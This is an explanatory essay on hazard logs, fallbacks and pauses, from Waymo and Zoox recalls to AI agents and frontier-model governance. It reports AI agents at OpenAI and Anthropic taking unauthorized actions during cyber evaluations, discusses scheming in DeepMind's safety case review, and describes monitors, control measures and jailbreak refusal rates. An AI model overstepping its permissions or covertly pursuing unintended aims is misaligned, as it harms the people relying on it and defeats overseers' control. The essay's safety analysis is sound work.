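Waymo filed a separate recall on 19 November over how its robotaxis respond to police hand signals. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a secondary account of the filing, describes a collision on 8 May. A robotaxi stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. The controller in the shuttle example had the same flaw, since it deleted a woman from its record because she had walked out of the camera's view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic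 control* reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November. That was 26 weeks after the collision, and it is too early to judge whether the repair will hold.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 105 vehicles in July. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. On 20 June, an empty Zoox car had driven into smoke at a Las Vegas fire scene that nobody had coned off. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that the car braked hard while trying to steer away, and that a remote employee then instructed it to reverse. The fallback of stopping and waiting for a person worked in this case, but only after the car had entered the scene.

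### A working feedback loop, or foreseeable hazards?

Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a Waymo spokesperson calling the November recalls "standard steps". There is a reasonable case for that view. US law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even after repairing it. Waymo filed a 2025 recall over collisions with chains and gates months after updating every car, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. The number of recalls therefore partly reflects how fully a company reports defects. Waymo also restricted its cars within a day of the San Antonio flood, and its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

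The opposing argument is that anyone who drives could have listed these hazards, since heavy rain floods roads and crews close lanes. The Phoenix construction zones had been planned in advance. Shortly before the Zoox recall, NHTSA's administrator had told developers to deal with "a clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and failing to recognise smoke and flares. Zoox described its incident as the only one of its kind. Both statements can be true, because a pattern across the industry may appear in each company's records as a single event. A hazard log should therefore include other companies' incidents.

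The second argument seems stronger for floods and closed lanes. The San Antonio car detected the water and slowed down, so the software already had a response to flooding, but an inadequate one. A track test that required the car to stop for deep water would probably have exposed this before April. Waymo's feedback loop restricted the cars quickly but was less effective at removing the hazards, since both came back. The lack of reported injuries is only modestly reassuring, because the car that the flood swept away in San Antonio happened to be empty. A falling crash rate is evidence of overall safety, but it can't show that a particular repair works.

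### What reopens a row

A change can create a hazard in a part of the system that nobody changed. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this behaviour appeared only with that release. An engineer who reopened only the hazard log entries about prediction errors would have missed the entry about school buses.

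Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin on 12 January 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate in November 2026, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A later update may have fixed what the first did not, but the lack of citations does not prove this, because a car can pass a bus without getting one.

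For the shuttle, the company could use the following rules.

| Change | Rows to reopen | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector, or a supplier's update | Every row that uses the detector's reports or miss rate | Old and new versions on the same recordings; staged misses |
| New prediction or control software | Every row in which the shuttle must stop, wait or stay still | Buses, hand signals, a person at the bumper |
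| New, moved or updated camera or lidar | Every row that uses that sensor, including as a monitor | Injected faults; low sun; water sprays |
| New brakes, tyres or passenger limit | Every row with a stopping distance | Slowest stop, fully loaded and on wet leaves |
| New route, speed limit, school or roadworks | Every row for that part of the loop | Time budget; simulated exits from the domain |
| Incident here or at another company | Its own row, and every row with the same protection | Reconstruction of the incident |
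| End of a temporary restriction | The row that led to it | The original failure, with the repair installed |

Changes to the site are the easiest to miss, because the company often doesn't make them. If a builder leaves a skip beside the kerb, people may appear six metres ahead of the shuttle instead of 25. At 7 metres per second, the time left before full braking must start falls from 2.4 seconds to nothing, even though the software, sensors and route haven't changed. Someone who has the authority to lower the speed limit on the spot therefore has to inspect the loop regularly.

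## Hazards and fallbacks for general-purpose models and agents

Engineers can look for new hazards by walking the shuttle's four-kilometre loop, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't inspect every setting in which it will be used, because users choose what the model is for, often long after its release. One customer may use it to draft letters while another connects it to a hospital's records. Many customers also run models as agents, which pursue a goal by issuing commands to other software, with few checks by a person along the way.

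General-purpose models and agents have no natural operational design domain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the capabilities of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) depend on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it. Responsibility is also harder to assign. A company that retrains a model it has bought for its own purposes is both a user and a producer, and there is no standard way to list which supplier is responsible for what.

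Agents also take many more actions than models that only answer questions. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI (2026) describes how models built for long tasks have more chances to do something unwanted because they are persistent. If one action in 10,000 is destructive (an illustrative figure), the chance that a task includes a destructive action is 0.2 per cent for a task of 20 actions and nearly 10 per cent for one of 1,000.

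### Khlaaf's domains, tried on a coding agent

Under Khlaaf's proposal to give AI systems a stated domain, assessors would examine each application separately, so a model used in ten products would need ten risk assessments. The same hazard may appear in several of them, but its causes and consequences can differ. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than certifying vehicles for every possible use.

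Khlaaf describes a domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the vector (the part of the system through which the hazard arises), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data or money. For each hazard, assessors have to consider every heading, even ones that seem irrelevant.

In this illustrative example, the shuttle company uses a coding agent to maintain its booking system and gives the agent a login to the production (live) database, which holds passengers' bookings. The first nine rows below follow Khlaaf's template, and the last three add what a fallback needs.

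| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design: one login opens both the test database and the live one |
| Hazard | Agent can delete or alter live bookings |
| Trigger event | A programmer asks the agent to clear out old test records, and it connects to the live database |
| Application | Transport bookings |
| People | Programmer; passengers; whoever approves risky commands |
| Vector | Software interface to the database |
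| Protected characteristic | Disability: bookings record who needs the wheelchair ramp |
| Assets | Booking data and fares |
| Potential effects | Passengers stranded after dark; shuttles sent without a ramp |
| Fallback trigger | A command that would change more than 100 live bookings, or delete any table or backup |
| Fallback | Block the command and revoke the login; restore a backup if data has changed; resume only after human approval |
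| Cannot be undone | Messages sent, data disclosed, rides missed |

The heading for protected characteristics is useful here because a team that saw the database only as a company asset could easily overlook the passenger who needs a ramp. But the template has no field for the agent's permissions or for whether its actions can be reversed, and these largely determine how much damage it can do.

A team also cannot work through every combination. Khlaaf's lists include 16 human roles, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which make 2,128 combinations for a single application even before counting vectors, so the lists are better used as prompts for the team's thinking.

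Writing down an agent's domain doesn't keep the agent within it. An agent instructed to work only on test records can still delete live bookings if its login gives it access to the live database. The company has to enforce the domain through permissions, for example with a separate login that can read live data but not change it.

### Which actions have a way back

A delete command can take effect in less than a second, so the database needs a block that acts before the command runs. Human review is much slower. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) says that when monitoring its own research, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

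A fallback procedure could take an hour, and software can do serious damage in less time. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty non-AI code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. A one-hour procedure is still useful against an agent that spends days on a task, but it is too slow to stop a single command from damaging a database.

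OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that the company planned to run while people used Astra, the model it was preparing to release in September 2026. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, it may ask the user to review the action first. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

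For the booking system, the right control depends on what the agent does (again illustrative).

| Action | Way back | Control needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a few bookings | Reverse them from the database's log | A log that the agent can't edit |
| Deletes all bookings | Restore a backup | Backups beyond the reach of the agent's login |
| Pays refunds | Ask for the money back; some people won't return it | Human approval above a set total |
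| Texts passengers that a service is cancelled | Send a correction; some have already left | Human approval |
| Sends passengers' data to an outside address | None | No outside connections |

A backup doesn't include bookings made after it was taken. If the last backup dates from 10.00, the agent deletes the table at 10.40, and passengers make 300 bookings an hour, the backup is missing 200 bookings. Slow errors are worse because they can end up in every backup. This happens if, for example, the agent puts the wrong pick-up time in one booking in 100, nobody notices for 40 days, and the company keeps backups for only 30. Revoking the agent's login may not stop the agent, because a session that is already open can continue until somebody closes it.

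The Simplex switch described earlier lets the learned controller act only while the shuttle can still stop. A similar rule would let the agent act alone only where the company has tested a way to undo the action, and require approval for everything else. This works only if approval requests are rare, because otherwise staff may start approving them unread, as the shuttle's remote operator might. Khlaaf also wants assessors to specify what the person should do, such as correct mistakes, slow the process down or take responsibility, because a vague role hides the risk.

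### Capability thresholds

Developers of frontier models mostly make their safety decisions without a particular application in mind. They use capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger specific protective measures. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

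Ziosi and colleagues object that such a threshold uses capability as a proxy for risk. Older industries limit the harm itself. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

| | Capability threshold | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | What the model can do in tests | What harm could occur in a stated use |
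| Result | A level, such as "High" or "Critical" | Severity and probability of each harm |
| Earliest use | Before anyone knows how customers will use the model | Once somebody has chosen a use |
| Main gap | Permissions and surroundings | Uses that nobody listed |

Even with a model far below the Critical threshold, the coding agent could wipe the booking database, because that takes only a login and one command. A model above the threshold couldn't touch the database without a connection to it. The threshold is therefore of little use to the shuttle company. It is useful to the developer, who has to decide how to protect a model before knowing how customers plan to use it, but customers still need to do their own hazard analysis.

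Companies also apply thresholds differently. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some stop a release when a model crosses a threshold, while others use thresholds to decide which safeguards to add. Many leave no safety margin for tests that underestimate a model. Some developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with an existing one, which can hide a gradual increase. If each release is 10 per cent riskier than the previous one, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times the original.

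### What reviewers found missing from Google DeepMind's safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

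*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped develop, so they came with firm views on what a safety case should contain.

DeepMind had described three routes to harm, in which the model sabotages code, research or decisions. The reviewers found no structured hazard log tracing each route to its causes, consequences and severity, and no argument that the list of routes was complete. DeepMind also set no numerical risk target, which is needed to determine how strong the evidence must be. It was unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to DeepMind's staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

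The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Their other example, Knight Capital, is weaker because its loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe harm. Because both cases were accidents and involved no stealth, they count more against DeepMind's broadest claim, that the model could not cause severe harm, than against the narrower claim about scheming.

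The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and worked from what it had published, so the missing documents may exist. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The gaps would be much less serious if it was written as research. The reviewers commend DeepMind for publishing the safety case and regard the gaps as typical of the field.

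*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a similar criticism of frontier AI safety cases in general. In established practice, engineers begin with hazards and maintain the safety case from early development until the system is retired. Frontier developers tend to write theirs for deployment and rely on tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence.

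### The developers' reasons, and what remains unsolved

Developers work differently partly because they can't list every use of a general-purpose model and have no long record of failures from which to calculate rates. DeepMind argued that a model is incapable of serious harm, which spared it from having to prove that the model's aims are good. The reviewers agree that this would be harder to prove. DeepMind also holds that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues reply that the company must still state what scale of harm its argument covers.

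Another objection comes from within AI safety research. Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt's argument that safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development.

These are good reasons not to demand a failure rate of one in a billion from a language model, but they are much weaker as reasons not to keep a hazard log, because a team can record a hazard, its causes and its owner without knowing its probability.

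Ziosi and colleagues list many problems that are still open, and deliberately propose no solutions. Several affect the methods in earlier sections directly:

- how to base limits on harm instead of capability;
- how to identify events that have never happened, when incident databases favour those that attracted publicity;
- how to judge protections that have hardly been used;
- how to combine risks as different as cyberattacks and discrimination, and whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

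Some of the open problems don't need new science. For example, the paper classes neglect of foreseeable misuse as an implementation shortcoming, so companies could start to correct it now. It also warns that developers often use their newest systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how developers make those decisions.

### Pauses as fallbacks

A developer can also stop training a model, restrict access to it or delay its release. As with the shuttle's brakes, somebody has to define the trigger for these organisational fallbacks, have the authority to act on it, and decide when normal work may resume.

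OpenAI and Anthropic used such fallbacks in the summer of 2026, after their agents took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity evaluations. In every case below, the company itself made the decision.

| Company's statement | Measure | Trigger | Trigger set in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 July | Paused internal access to a long-running model | New kinds of failure in internal use | None stated |
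| OpenAI, 7 August | Paused Astra work that lacked stricter security | Tests could not rule out "Critical" | Yes |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Paused some training for two weeks; held back its largest planned run | Its agents' incident and the Astra finding | Partly: only the Astra threshold |
| OpenAI, 1 September | Limited access to Astra's advanced cyber features | Astra met the "Critical" threshold | Yes |
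| Anthropic, 31 August | Halted external cyber evaluations; paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Three incidents | None stated |

After Claude took unauthorized actions, Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. Anthropic also briefly stopped its own cyber tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

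The 7 August trigger is the clearest example of one set in advance. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the Critical level, so that it could plan its response. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI acted as soon as it could not rule out that level, 25 days before it announced that Astra had reached it. This gave it some of the safety margin that Ziosi and colleagues find missing elsewhere.

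After the incident with its agents, OpenAI went through stages much like the shuttle's. It first paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. The largest training run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

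Only a small group of testers initially gets Astra's advanced cyber features, which limits exposure. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, so about one in 12 got past the model itself. Further filters and monitoring are meant to catch those.

Capability thresholds would not have been enough to prevent the incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes Anthropic blaming them on poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, none of which is a capability. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe, and OpenAI's tests had also missed the failures that led it to pause the long-running model. Developers therefore also need triggers based on what happens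 in use.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but by its own account, its monitoring did not cover all research runs in which models used tools. A hazard log might have exposed this gap. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe had a similar weakness, since Volvo's emergency braking was fitted but switched off. OpenAI bases its belief on its own tests after the event, which are only moderate evidence that the safeguards would have worked.

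The conditions for resuming work are as important as the trigger for pausing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that most training had resumed, while some high-risk environments would stay paused until somebody reviewed them manually or an updated monitoring program was ready. These conditions are specific, but Anthropic decides whether it has met them, as OpenAI did before restarting its largest run, whereas Waymo has to satisfy California's regulator before its driverless cars can return to the state's freeways.

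Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards. It removed that commitment in February 2026 but still paused some training that summer. Without a published trigger, outsiders can't predict what would make a company pause or judge whether it should have paused sooner. Anthropic now supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of frontier development. For this approach to work as a fallback, someone outside the companies would need access to the test results and the authority to order a pause.
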